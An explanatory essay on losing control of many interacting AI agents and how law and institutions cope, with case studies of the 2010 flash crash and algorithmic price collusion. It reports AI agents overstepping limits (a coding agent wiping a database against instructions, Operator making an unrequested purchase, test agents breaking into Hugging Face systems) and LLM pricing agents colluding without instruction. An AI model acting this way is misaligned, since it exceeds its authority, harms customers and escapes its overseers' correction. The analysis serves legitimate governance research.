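# Loss of control over multiple interacting AI systems as a risk to legal and social regimes

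## Losing control of several AI systems, and what law and institutions assume

Loss of control over AI is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop one or more AI systems. Most writing on the subject is about a single, very capable system. But companies increasingly run AI systems in large numbers, and the systems buy, sell, negotiate and write software alongside one another, often for different owners. Whether people keep control in that setting is a question about law and institutions as well as engineering, because courts, markets and regulators assume that some person chose an act and can answer for it. It is unclear how well they work when no person chose the act.

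Most of these systems are AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model given a task and tools (such as a browser, a company account or a place to run code), and it acts over many steps without a person choosing each one. Each running copy of a model is called an instance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances. A thousand agents may therefore be instances of the same model, with the same tendencies and blind spots. Each may also serve a different principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The developer that made the model and the deployer that put it to use can be separate from the principals and from each other.

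The control at risk is operational control, meaning the practical ability to direct, correct and stop a system while it runs. A company may own a model and hold every password but still lack operational control of its agents, because they act faster than anyone reads the logs or because nobody knows that something needs to be stopped.

### How much control has to go

Experts disagree about where loss of control begins, which matters now that California and the European Union use the term in their rules for AI developers. The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, gives one of the narrower definitions. In the wording that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noted that this leaves unclear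 whether a case counts if people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and expense. The report's latest wording includes such cases, since it requires that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control more loosely, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, regardless of how hard it would be to regain control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, wrote it after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

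Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to get past the competing definitions by looking at what people describe when they describe loss of control. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and kept the 12 with enough detail for a dollar estimate of the damage. They rated each by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and arrived at three degrees:

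- Deviation covers events that do some harm but are easy to stop. The examples are real ones. A coding system wiped a production database after an instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
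- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted threshold at which the US government's 2011 risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues use "loss of control" only for cases above that line.

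Stix and colleagues' argument for drawing the line there is weaker than their taxonomy. The least costly of their 12 scenarios does about $30 billion of damage, and they infer that the term "loss of control" does not cover anything as small as the incidents seen so far. This inference is weak because people who write scenarios pick dramatic ones. The measurement also has a problem, which is that the scores for severity and persistence use the same dollar figure. Severity is scored as 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which puts the national threshold at 62 and a loss of $550 trillion at 100. Every scenario therefore lands on the diagonal of the chart, which leaves no place for a harm that costs little in any one year but cannot be undone. Damage to a court or a regulator could easily be of that kind. The categories of harm among the 12 scenarios range from pandemics and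 war to economic disruption, and none covers a breakdown of law or public administration. Stix and colleagues do allow that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that this literature, Stix and colleagues included, never says what control is. Their own answer is that control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, ones that are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. Someone in control needs four things:

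- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working control loop, which means sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including the capacity to act often enough and soon enough (the term from cybernetics is "requisite variety");
- subsystems whose goals fit the overall goal and one another.

This definition is general enough to cover a political party or a schoolteacher, so it also covers a regulator. A regulator senses through reports and inspections, decides by its procedures, and intervenes with orders and fines. If the reports arrive three months late, its control loop has a fault even though its legal powers are intact. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and that disruption alone can make people lose it, without any AI gaining it.

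These definitions classify the wiped database very differently. Under the International AI Safety Report's wording it was not a loss of control, since people regained control quickly and cheaply. Under Stix and colleagues' definitions it was a Deviation, which falls short of loss of control. It arguably meets the UN panel's definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system. On Chin and colleagues' account, the company lost control of one thing it cared about and kept control of nearly everything else. The wider reading is more useful for legal questions, provided that loss of control is treated as a matter of degree. Courts hear disputes over $50,000 as well as $50 billion, and a rule can stop working long before the harm is catastrophic.

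### Why several systems are a different problem

Loss of control is usually attributed to misalignment, which means that a system pursues something its developer or user did not intend. But people can also lose control of a multi-agent system in which every agent does what its own user wants. A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warns that highly capable agents could develop problematic behaviours when they interact, even if no individual agent has an alignment problem.

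Hammond and colleagues argue in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals want different things. They add that errors that are acceptable in one agent can compound across a network, and that a group of agents may develop capabilities or goals that nobody can attribute to any one member.

Their taxonomy sorts failures by the agents' goals and by what people wanted from the system. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents whose goals differ. Collusion is cooperation in a setting, such as a market, where people wanted the agents to compete. The harm from collusion falls on outsiders and can occur with or without an explicit agreement.

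People can lose control of AI systems even when little goes wrong, as a hypothetical case shows. Two hotel chains each have an AI agent that buys bed linen. Both agents can sign contracts, and both are instructed to lower the price per sheet and never run short. A supplier offers a discount on joint orders, so the agents sign a pooling contract with each other. Each chain must order at least as much as its partner, and a chain that pulls out owes six months of both chains' orders. The agents take turns updating their orders, one each day, and to be safe each sets its order 5% above the partner's latest one. After thirty turns, the order is 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3 times its original size. The price per sheet has fallen, and that is the figure both managers see on their screens. No employee has seen the contract, and staff first learn of it when a warehouse worker has no room for the sheets.

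Neither agent broke an instruction, and testing either one alone would probably have found nothing, because the runaway order came from the interaction between them. Hammond and colleagues would class this as miscoordination, since both chains wanted a moderate supply at a low price and neither got it. If the pool had also cut a rival chain off from the supplier, a competition lawyer might call it collusion. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the control loop failed at sensing. Either chain could have switched off its agent on any of the thirty days, but neither had a reason to.

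Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that make such failures more likely, and three of them are especially relevant to law. The first is network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections changes the behaviour of the whole group. One form is correlated failure among similar agents, which is difficult for institutions because many errors can arrive at once. Suppose a thousand agents each make a serious error on one day in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the group makes about one a day, which insurers, courts and complaints desks can handle. If all the agents are instances of one model with a shared flaw, the same average can mean no errors for nearly three years and then a thousand in a day.

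Selection pressures work more slowly. A firm that keeps the agents that win the best terms and drops the others may end up with agents that bluff or conceal, though nobody asked for either. Emergent agency, the most speculative of the three, is the idea that new goals or capabilities can arise from combining individually innocuous systems.

The taxonomy describes what could happen but not how often. Hammond and colleagues say that new evaluation methods will be needed to find out how likely and how severe these risks are. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) extend the analysis from groups of agents to society at large by constructing two scenarios, one of an electricity grid full of trading agents and one of a welfare system that drifts into scoring citizens. The scenarios make the mechanisms easier to picture but add no evidence that they occur.

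### What law takes for granted

A legal regime is a body of rules and the courts, regulators and procedures that apply it. A social regime is an established arrangement through which people coordinate, such as a market, a profession, a public service or an election. The two depend on each other, since few markets would last long without courts to enforce contracts. Either can be damaged suddenly or gradually. Darius and colleagues contrast a blackout that brings a society to a halt with the slow polarisation that they attribute partly to social media's ranking algorithms.

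Legal rules differ between countries and fields of law, but most assume that conduct involves an identifiable actor, a state of mind, foreseeable harm, a traceable chain of cause and effect, a trustworthy record, and someone a court can order to stop. AI agents make all six assumptions less reliable.

Law imposes duties on people and organisations, so when an AI agent does damage, someone has to find the person or company behind it. Many crimes also require intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bengio said in September 2026 that AI agents had taken actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Nobody can convict the agents, and the people who ran them may not have intended those actions. Agents often leave written reasoning that reads like a plan, but it is doubtful what such text proves. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026)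 argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that it reflects only what output is plausible given the training data and the context, and that readers should not infer intention from it.

Foreseeability matters most in negligence, the branch of law under which people pay for harm that reasonable care would have avoided. How it will apply to agents is unsettled. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, which would favour victims. Hawthorne, however, warns in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties, because a company could take every reasonable precaution, still cause harm and owe the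 victims nothing.

Causation gets harder to establish with each additional agent. In the linen case, each chain can correctly say that its own agent's rule was harmless until it interacted with the other's. A judge can resolve that between two parties, but when several hundred agents react to one another, there may be no answer to whose act caused the harm. Hammond and colleagues list liability for multi-agent harms and the diffusion of accountability among the problems their taxonomy leaves for governance and ethics.

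The record and the order to stop get less attention, perhaps because they seem administrative. Courts reconstruct events from documents and testimony. If the only account of what an agent did is a log that the agent wrote or could alter, the court cannot test that account by cross-examination, as it could a witness's testimony. An injunction, likewise, is only as effective as its recipient's operational control. A company ordered to halt its agents could comply in full, yet the harm would continue if the company could not find every instance or if agents belonging to others were now causing the harm.

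None of this puts AI agents beyond the law. Legal systems have long had rules that don't depend on all six. Employers are liable for what their employees do at work, and under strict liability some people, such as keepers of wild animals, must pay for harm without proof of fault. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes that would make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct. Tucker and colleagues reject the "loss of control" framing. They argue that it turns corporate misconduct into a technical mystery and moves blame from the company to the model, when liability for corporate misbehaviour already gives sufficient grounds for action. They are responding to a brief in which the UN panel accepts that liability can place costs on those responsible but says there are difficult questions about causation, reasonable care, and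 losses too large for one firm to cover.

Tucker and colleagues' argument is persuasive when a single company built the agents, ran them and failed to contain them. In that situation the actor is known, and calling the episode a loss of control adds little to the legal case. The argument is weaker in the linen case, where neither of the two companies did anything unusual, and weaker still when the agents have many owners who have never heard of one another.

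### Four ways to damage a regime

A loss of control damages a regime only when it leaves the regime unable to do its job. If the two hotel chains go to court and a judge unwinds the contract, contract law has done its job. A regime can lose that ability in four ways.

1. No one answers for the harm. Attribution fails, attribution being the work of tracing an act or a harm to a person or organisation that the law can hold to account.
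2. The conduct falls outside the wording of the rule. A statute forbids competitors to agree on prices, say, and their agents arrive at the same prices without anything that a court would call an agreement.
3. Harm outruns correction. The rule applies and everyone knows whom it binds, but the damage is complete, or has spread too far, before anyone with authority can act.
4. The institution no longer needs people. Agents do so much of the work of a market or a public office that it keeps running without human labour, attention or consent, and people lose the leverage these gave them. Researchers call the broader argument gradual disempowerment.

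These four categories of damage are a working device for comparing cases as different as a stock-market crash and a computer break-in. A single case can involve more than one of them. No statute and none of the taxonomies above use these categories.

These problems differ in which assumptions fail and in what would fix them. When no one can be held responsible, the assumptions that fail are about who acted, what caused the harm and what was recorded. Better logs or a rule that assigns responsibility in advance may help. A gap in a rule's wording usually concerns the state of mind or the agreement that the rule requires. A legislature can close it, but only after someone has noticed it, and probably only after some harm has gone unpunished. When harm exceeds an institution's ability to correct it, new wording achieves little by itself, because the institution lacks speed or reach. It needs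 a way to stop the activity before a person has understood it.

An institution that no longer needs people may still satisfy all six assumptions. Every act could have an owner on paper, every log could be accurate, and every order to stop could work if somebody gave it. Lawsuits and incident reports are therefore unlikely to reveal this kind of damage. Better evidence would be who still makes the decisions and whether anyone outside the institution could make it change what it does.

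## The flash crash of 2010 and the rules of the stock market

Financial firms handed much of their trading to software years before anyone built AI agents. On 6 May 2010, their programs reacted to one another and drove the Dow Jones Industrial Average down about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. The index recovered nearly all of the loss in the next fifteen minutes. The market lost and regained close to $1 trillion in value, and no news could explain either movement.

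The trading programs involved in the flash crash were much simpler than today's AI agents, but nobody controlled the system they formed. Exchanges keep unusually good records, so researchers could study the crash almost second by second.

### How the fall fed on itself

The US regulators of the stock and futures markets, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash. Their staffs published a joint report in September 2010, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited version of the report's summary.

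The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shareholdings. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed, and it completed the order in about twenty minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual orders with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

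High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably the first buyers. They rarely hold much for long. After they had built up about 3,300 contracts, they began selling them, largely to other high-frequency traders, who also resold them. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This reselling counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

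Some simple arithmetic shows why the other programs mattered. Let U be the number of contracts that would have traded each minute anyway, and suppose that each contract the fund sells changes hands k more times within the minute. Volume in minute t is then

V(t) = U + 0.09 × (1 + k) × V(t − 1).

If k is 0, volume settles at about 1.1 times U, so the fund's program barely speeds itself up. If k is 5, volume settles at about 2.2 times U. If k is above roughly 10, volume keeps growing until something breaks the loop. The real market was more complicated, but a selling rule that is stable by itself can clearly become unstable because of what other programs do with the contracts.

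By 2:45 p.m. the E-mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and standing offers to buy it had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. Then an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

A separate crisis in individual shares began as the E-mini was recovering. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price movement so that staff could check the data. Each pause was prudent, but so many firms paused, and so many then stayed out, that some shares had almost no buyers. Sell orders were executed against "stub quotes", which were token quotes far from the market price that market makers kept in place because the rules required them to quote continuously. Accenture traded at $39.98 at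 2:46 p.m., at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50. Most shares had returned to reasonable prices by about 3 p.m.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed the blame placed on the fund because the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was being carried out. Those figures are correct, but volume is a poor measure of the order's effect when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those who were adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in that time, more than the difference between the two.

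### Who caused it

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records of every E-mini trade, labelled by account, to test the suspicion that high-frequency traders caused the crash. In the 2014 version, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last few contracts on offer at each price just ahead of slower traders.

Kirilenko and colleagues later published a version in the *Journal of Finance* that is more cautious about what caused the crash and gives more detail about how traders behaved. They picked out 16 high-frequency accounts from over 15,000 and compared their trading during the crash with their trading on the three days before it. As prices fell, the relationship between the price and what these accounts bought and sold did not change significantly, but the slower market makers did change their behaviour. The high-frequency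 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a 75,000-contract order.

This doesn't clear the fast traders, since habits that do little harm on a calm day can still speed up a fall in prices. But a regulator watching those 16 accounts for unusual conduct would have seen very little, because the danger came from the way they normally traded once market conditions had changed.

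Prosecutors suspected someone else, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house. Police in London arrested him in April 2015, almost five years after the crash. He had been "spoofing", or placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept several huge sell orders a few steps away from the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. On the day of the crash, it changed these orders more than 81,000 times, and they made up 20–29% of all the sell orders on the book. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

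It is much more doubtful that Sarao caused the crash. His program's orders were cancelled at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the full order book to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the market price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They called it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, and argued that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen such a result. They could not rule it out, because they had no access to other firms' programs, some of which might have reacted to his orders. But Aldrich said in UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market 'flash crash'* (2016) that the spoofing allegations themselves were "100 percent correct".

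The courts could punish Sarao without deciding whether he caused the crash. The British judge who heard the extradition case doubted his alleged role in it, Fortune (2016) reported, but noted that the day of the crash was only one of about 400 trading days in the US case. Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and a civil order required him to pay more than $38 million. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention, taking account of his extensive help to prosecutors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). The offences depended on what he meant to do with his own orders, which a court can establish, so the prosecution did not have to prove what thousands of other programs did next.

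Other explanations remain open. Aldrich and his co-authors found that during the fall, reports of trades in a large index fund reached the market with growing delays of up to 90 seconds, and that the recovery began just after those reports started to carry a "delayed" label. The late data may have scared buyers away, or the rush of trading may have caused the delays. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, point to a breakdown of arbitrage, the trading that keeps prices in different markets in line. One of the two wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause is still not understood. I don't expect better records alone to settle the question, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without a particular trader to see what would have changed.

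### How the rules changed

The stock market recovered in twenty minutes. Its rules took between five weeks and ten years, depending on the repair.

| Repair | Damage it addressed | Time from the crash until it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the most extreme trades | Harm outruns correction | Same day |
| Five-minute pauses in single shares | Harm outruns correction | 5 weeks |
| Ban on stub quotes | Conduct falls outside the rule's wording | 7 months |
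| Risk checks before a broker's orders reach the market | Harm outruns correction; no one answers | 14 months |
| Express ban on spoofing in futures | Conduct falls outside the rule's wording | 14 months |
| Price bands | Harm outruns correction | About 3 years |
| Consolidated audit trail | No one answers | About 10 years |

On the evening of the crash, the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. They cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. level, so sales at half price stood. Trading firms told the regulators that uncertainty over which trades would stand had made them reluctant to buy during the crash. In September 2010 the SEC approved more objective rules for cancelling trades.

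Trading halts, known as circuit breakers, were the quickest lasting fix. The US already had market-wide circuit breakers, but the fall was too small to trigger them. From June 2010, trading in the larger shares was also paused for five minutes if their price moved 10% within five minutes. This rule was modelled on the CME's five-second stop, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but no trades went through. The exchange then reopened with an auction. The stop could work without anyone understanding the crash or even noticing it. How much the stop helped is disputed, because Aldrich and his co-authors think the corrected data labels may have mattered as much. FIA, the futures industry's association, also reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders on the book stayed much lower than before.

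Price bands, which the SEC approved in 2012 and exchanges phased in from 2013, block any trade too far from the recent average price, so a share can no longer fall from $40 to a cent in three minutes. But on 24 August 2015 the bands set off more than 1,200 trading pauses, many in exchange-traded funds, and the pauses made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. Madhavan had warned in a 2012 study for the CFA Institute that, although the reforms should help, another flash crash with a different trigger was still possible.

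The broker checks came from a rule that the SEC proposed before the crash and adopted in November 2010. A broker that gives customers direct access to an exchange must first run their orders through its own automatic limits. The rule might not have stopped the mutual fund's order, which the fund could afford, but it makes a licensed firm responsible for every order. In 2012, the checks failed to stop faulty software at the broker Knight Capital from losing over $460 million in about 45 minutes, but the SEC still knew whom to penalise and under which rule.

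Two of the reforms closed gaps in the wording of the rules. Market makers could meet their duty to quote a price by offering to buy at one cent, so the new rule required quotes reasonably close to the market price. Congress also explicitly banned spoofing in futures, effective July 2011. The order against Sarao therefore treats his conduct on the day of the crash as price manipulation and counts spoofing violations only from that July.

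Attribution took the longest to fix. Kirilenko and his co-authors could follow every account trading the E-mini because it trades in one place, but shares trade on many venues, and no single record covered them all. The SEC ordered a consolidated audit trail in 2012, approved the plan for it in 2016, and began receiving data in 2020. The trail covers orders as well as completed trades. This matters a great deal in a case like Sarao's, because the E-mini records that Kirilenko's group used showed only completed trades, and almost none of Sarao's spoof orders were executed. Regulators also needed to learn what to look for. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that Sarao explained his methods to them and that the government reprogrammed its detection software as a result.

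None of the repairs dealt with the fourth kind of damage, an institution that no longer needs people. In 2010 the market still needed them. When their systems paused, some firms traded by hand, though they could follow only a few shares at a time. Buyers came back partly because people had checked the data.

### AI agents in the same market

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and then sell at the same time under stress. It added that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, without anyone intending this. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund had advised authorities and exchanges to consider whether AI-driven trading calls for new or modified circuit breakers. Neither institution pointed to a crash that AI agents had already caused.

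The feedback loop applies most directly to AI agents. The fund's program used trading volume as a sign of how easily the market could absorb its sales, but volume stopped being a good sign once other programs were producing it. An AI agent that judges demand from other agents' activity can make the same mistake. The pauses also show that assessing the safety of each agent separately can miss a risk. An agent that stops when conditions look strange is safer by itself, but a thousand instances of one model may all stop at once, leaving nobody to buy.

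Halts may work less well against agents that adapt. The fund's program did not account for the coming pause, but an agent that has learned how circuit breakers work might sell early to get out before a halt, which would bring the halt closer. Assigning blame could also become harder. Sarao's program had one evident purpose, which he could explain to investigators. If an agent worked out a similar tactic by itself, its owner might not know why it placed the orders, so intent would be hard to prove.

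The repairs succeeded because they could build on controls the market already had. The E-mini traded on a single exchange that could stop it within a second. Every order in the stock market passed through a licensed broker that could lose its licence. Exchanges could also undo a trade because they knew the share's price from a few minutes earlier. The same powers apply to AI agents that trade on regulated exchanges, whatever model they run on, but no one can halt all the agents acting across the open internet. Even ordinary commerce has no circuit breaker for software that sets the price of petrol or a hotel room.

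## Pricing algorithms and the law against price-fixing

Competition law aims to stop sellers from raising prices together by prohibiting agreements between them. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", a looser category for companies that knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competing. A seller that watches a rival's prices and decides by itself not to undercut them has generally broken neither rule, even if the rival reasons in the same way and customers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion.

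There are decent reasons for not outlawing tacit collusion. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that it is hard to be certain that collusion caused a high price, and that when people coordinate silently, the rule they follow exists only in their heads. Messages and meetings, by contrast, leave evidence. It would also be absurd to ban firms from taking rivals' prices into account, since that is much of what competing on price involves. Leaving tacit collusion alone was tolerable partly because people find it hard to coordinate without talking.

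Pricing software strains this compromise. If programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, and without their owners intending it, customers suffer the harm the law exists to prevent, but its wording does not cover the conduct. Each owner keeps operational control in a narrow sense, since it can switch its program off or set a price by hand. But the owners may not know what strategies their programs follow, and none of them controls how the programs respond to one another.

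### How high prices can last without an agreement

Suppose two sellers set prices once a round. If both charge the high price, each earns 10 a round. A seller that undercuts the other earns 18 in that round, because it takes most of the customers. From then on, the rival punishes it by charging the low price too, and each earns 4 a round.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller gives to next round's profit relative to this round's. Profit two rounds away counts for δ², and so on. Keeping the high price is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 18 now and 4 in every later round, or 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ). The high price therefore holds if

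10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ, so δ must be at least 8/14, or about 0.57. Undercutting gains 8 once and loses 6 in every later round, so it is unprofitable for a seller who cares enough about later rounds. The sellers don't have to send each other messages, since each only has to see the other's price and expect retaliation for undercutting.

Software makes both conditions easier to meet. If sellers reprice daily, even an owner who discounts the future by 10% a year has a δ above 0.999. Programs can also detect a price cut almost immediately. If the rival instead took two rounds to react, the undercutter would earn 18 twice, and the threshold for δ would rise to the square root of 8/14, about 0.76.

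This calculation shows that high prices can last, but not that sellers will arrive at them, since the same two sellers could also charge the low price forever. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that repeated-game theory identifies the outcomes sellers can sustain but not the one a particular program will reach. To find that out, researchers have to build the programs and let them compete.

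### Programs that learn by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested pricing programs that used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price, given the sellers' recent prices. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. The programs had no prior information about the market, could not communicate, and were not instructed to collude. They consistently reached prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below what a monopolist would charge.

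The programs also learned to punish price cuts: when one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. A short punishment can be enough to deter a cut. In the game above, one round would not be enough at any value of δ, but two rounds would be if δ were at least about 0.76.

The punishments matter because high prices alone could mean that the programs set prices badly. Calvano and colleagues cite an older experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which short-sighted programs with no memory, and so no way to punish a rival, restricted supply even more than far-sighted ones. A firm would soon get rid of software that failed in this way, but it would have good reason to keep software that colluded profitably. In Calvano and colleagues' own experiments, collusion weakened with three or four sellers but did not disappear.

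The main objection is that the programs learn extremely slowly. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, although they began raising prices much earlier. At one price change an hour, 200,000 rounds would take almost 23 years. Bichler and colleagues add that later studies found the result depended on how much the programs experiment and how similar they are.

Some evidence does come from a real market, however. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the full study behind Clark and Ershov's article of the same name, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. There was no published list of stations using the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in four markers: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices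 and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers changed within four weeks, which was true of about 20% of stations. Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software.

Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but only at stations with a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. An earlier draft by Assad put the average at 9% and the rise in two-station markets at 28%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The margin is a small part of the price of petrol, so drivers would have seen a much smaller percentage increase. Where all stations had adopted, they also became more likely to match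 a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price rise, which looks a lot like punishment for undercutting.

The German study cannot show what kind of coordination took place because, as Clark and Ershov acknowledge, nobody observed which software each station used. If every station in a town bought from one vendor, the vendor's program may have drawn on all their data. If they bought from different vendors, the programs must have learned separately not to undercut one another. The law treats these two cases very differently, even though drivers pay the same in both.

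### Language models as sellers

The objection about slow learning applies much less to language models, because their developers have already trained them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds, which would take less than two weeks at one price change an hour. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds along with its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

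Fish and colleagues ran this market 21 times with each of two prompts. One told the agents not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the other reminded them that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, but were higher with the first. With that prompt, prices were sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and the two firms' combined profit came close to the monopoly maximum. In February 2026 the researchers repeated this version with GPT-5.2. The agents charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

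To find out why, the researchers restarted the GPT-4 runs from an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set the price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting lowered them by about as much. A model's written reasoning is usually weak evidence of why it acted, but here changing the notes changed the price. The effects are small, and replacing the notes also erased whatever else the agent had written. Still, the results suggest that concern about retaliation helps keep prices up, as it does in the repeated game.

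A merchant could use such an agent without suspecting any of this. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead a seller to collude, the answer was no.

A second objection is that real sellers differ from each other more than two agents running on the same model do. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1.

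| Sellers in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on its rival's past prices, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
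| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the predictions of the repeated game. A short-sighted seller falls below the threshold and undercuts, and a seller that cannot see price cuts cannot punish them. The German finding that margins in small markets rose only when every station adopted pricing algorithms is also consistent with those predictions. But three sellers kept prices higher than two did, and a difference in model size did not help buyers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Many local markets have only two or three sellers, which may well choose the same popular model.

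Pricing agents' sensitivity to prompts makes the problem worse for regulators, though it is sometimes cited as a reason to doubt this whole line of research. A seller who writes a sensible prompt cannot easily tell what prices it will lead to. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which in theory should weaken collusion, but the average price barely changed (1.685 instead of 1.689). When Keppo and colleagues gave their agents definite time horizons, pairs of short-sighted agents did compete. Perhaps a general preference for early profit is too vague to make a model short-sighted.

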